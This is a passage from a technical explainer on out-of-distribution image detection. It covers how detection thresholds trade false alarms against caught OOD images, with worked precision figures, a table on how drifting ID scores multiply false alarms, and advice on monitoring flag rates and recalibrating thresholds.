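The threshold fixes the number of false alarms in advance, so even a detector that caught every OOD image would be wrong in five out of six alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were OOD, ASH-B would catch 773 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so 63% of its alarms would be right.

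Whether a precision of 13.5% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person only takes a quick look at each flagged image, 572 checks may be reasonable for catching 77 unknown objects. But if every alarm stops a machine, 495 needless stops would probably make the system unusable. The detector also reduces the share of OOD images among the accepted ones from 1% to about 0.24%.

Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer OOD images. A threshold that accepts 99% of ID images would raise only 99 false alarms. If the detector still caught 50 OOD images, 34% of the alarms would be correct. FPR95 can't be used to check whether the detector would catch 50, because it measures performance only at the 95% threshold, and the best method at 95% may not be the best at 99%. Anyone who needs few false alarms should therefore compare detectors at the threshold they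 intend to use.

### When ordinary inputs change

The threshold stays fixed while the images may change. A new camera, dirt on the lens or winter light can lower the scores of images that still show known classes, and more of them then fall below the threshold. As an illustration, suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution, and that the detector still catches 77 OOD images:

| Fall in the average ID score | ID images flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
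|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 495 | 13.5% |
| Half a standard deviation | 12.6% | about 1,250 | 5.8% |
| One standard deviation | 26% | about 2,570 | 2.9% |

A modest drop in the scores can multiply the false alarms. If the scores rise, false alarms become rarer, but the threshold is lower than it needs to be for a 5% false alarm rate.

Liu and Qin provide some evidence that mild changes to the images make detection worse. They replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with versions altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The average AUROC of their score, fDBD, fell from 94.20% to 91.91% at the mildest level and 90.86% at the next. They didn't test an energy score, and because AUROC doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, it doesn't measure how many extra false alarms the changes would cause.

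An operator can monitor the share of images that the system flags, which requires no labels. In the example, this share should be about 5.7%. A rise to 13% could mean that ID scores have fallen by half a standard deviation, or that the share of OOD images has grown from 1% to about 11%. The operator can tell which only by looking at some of the flagged images.

If the ID images have changed, the threshold should be recomputed from recent images that someone has confirmed to be ID. Using all recent images unchecked is risky because a threshold at their 5th percentile always flags 5% of them, so if 10% are OOD, at least half of the OOD images will pass. With ReAct, the cut-off c may also need updating.
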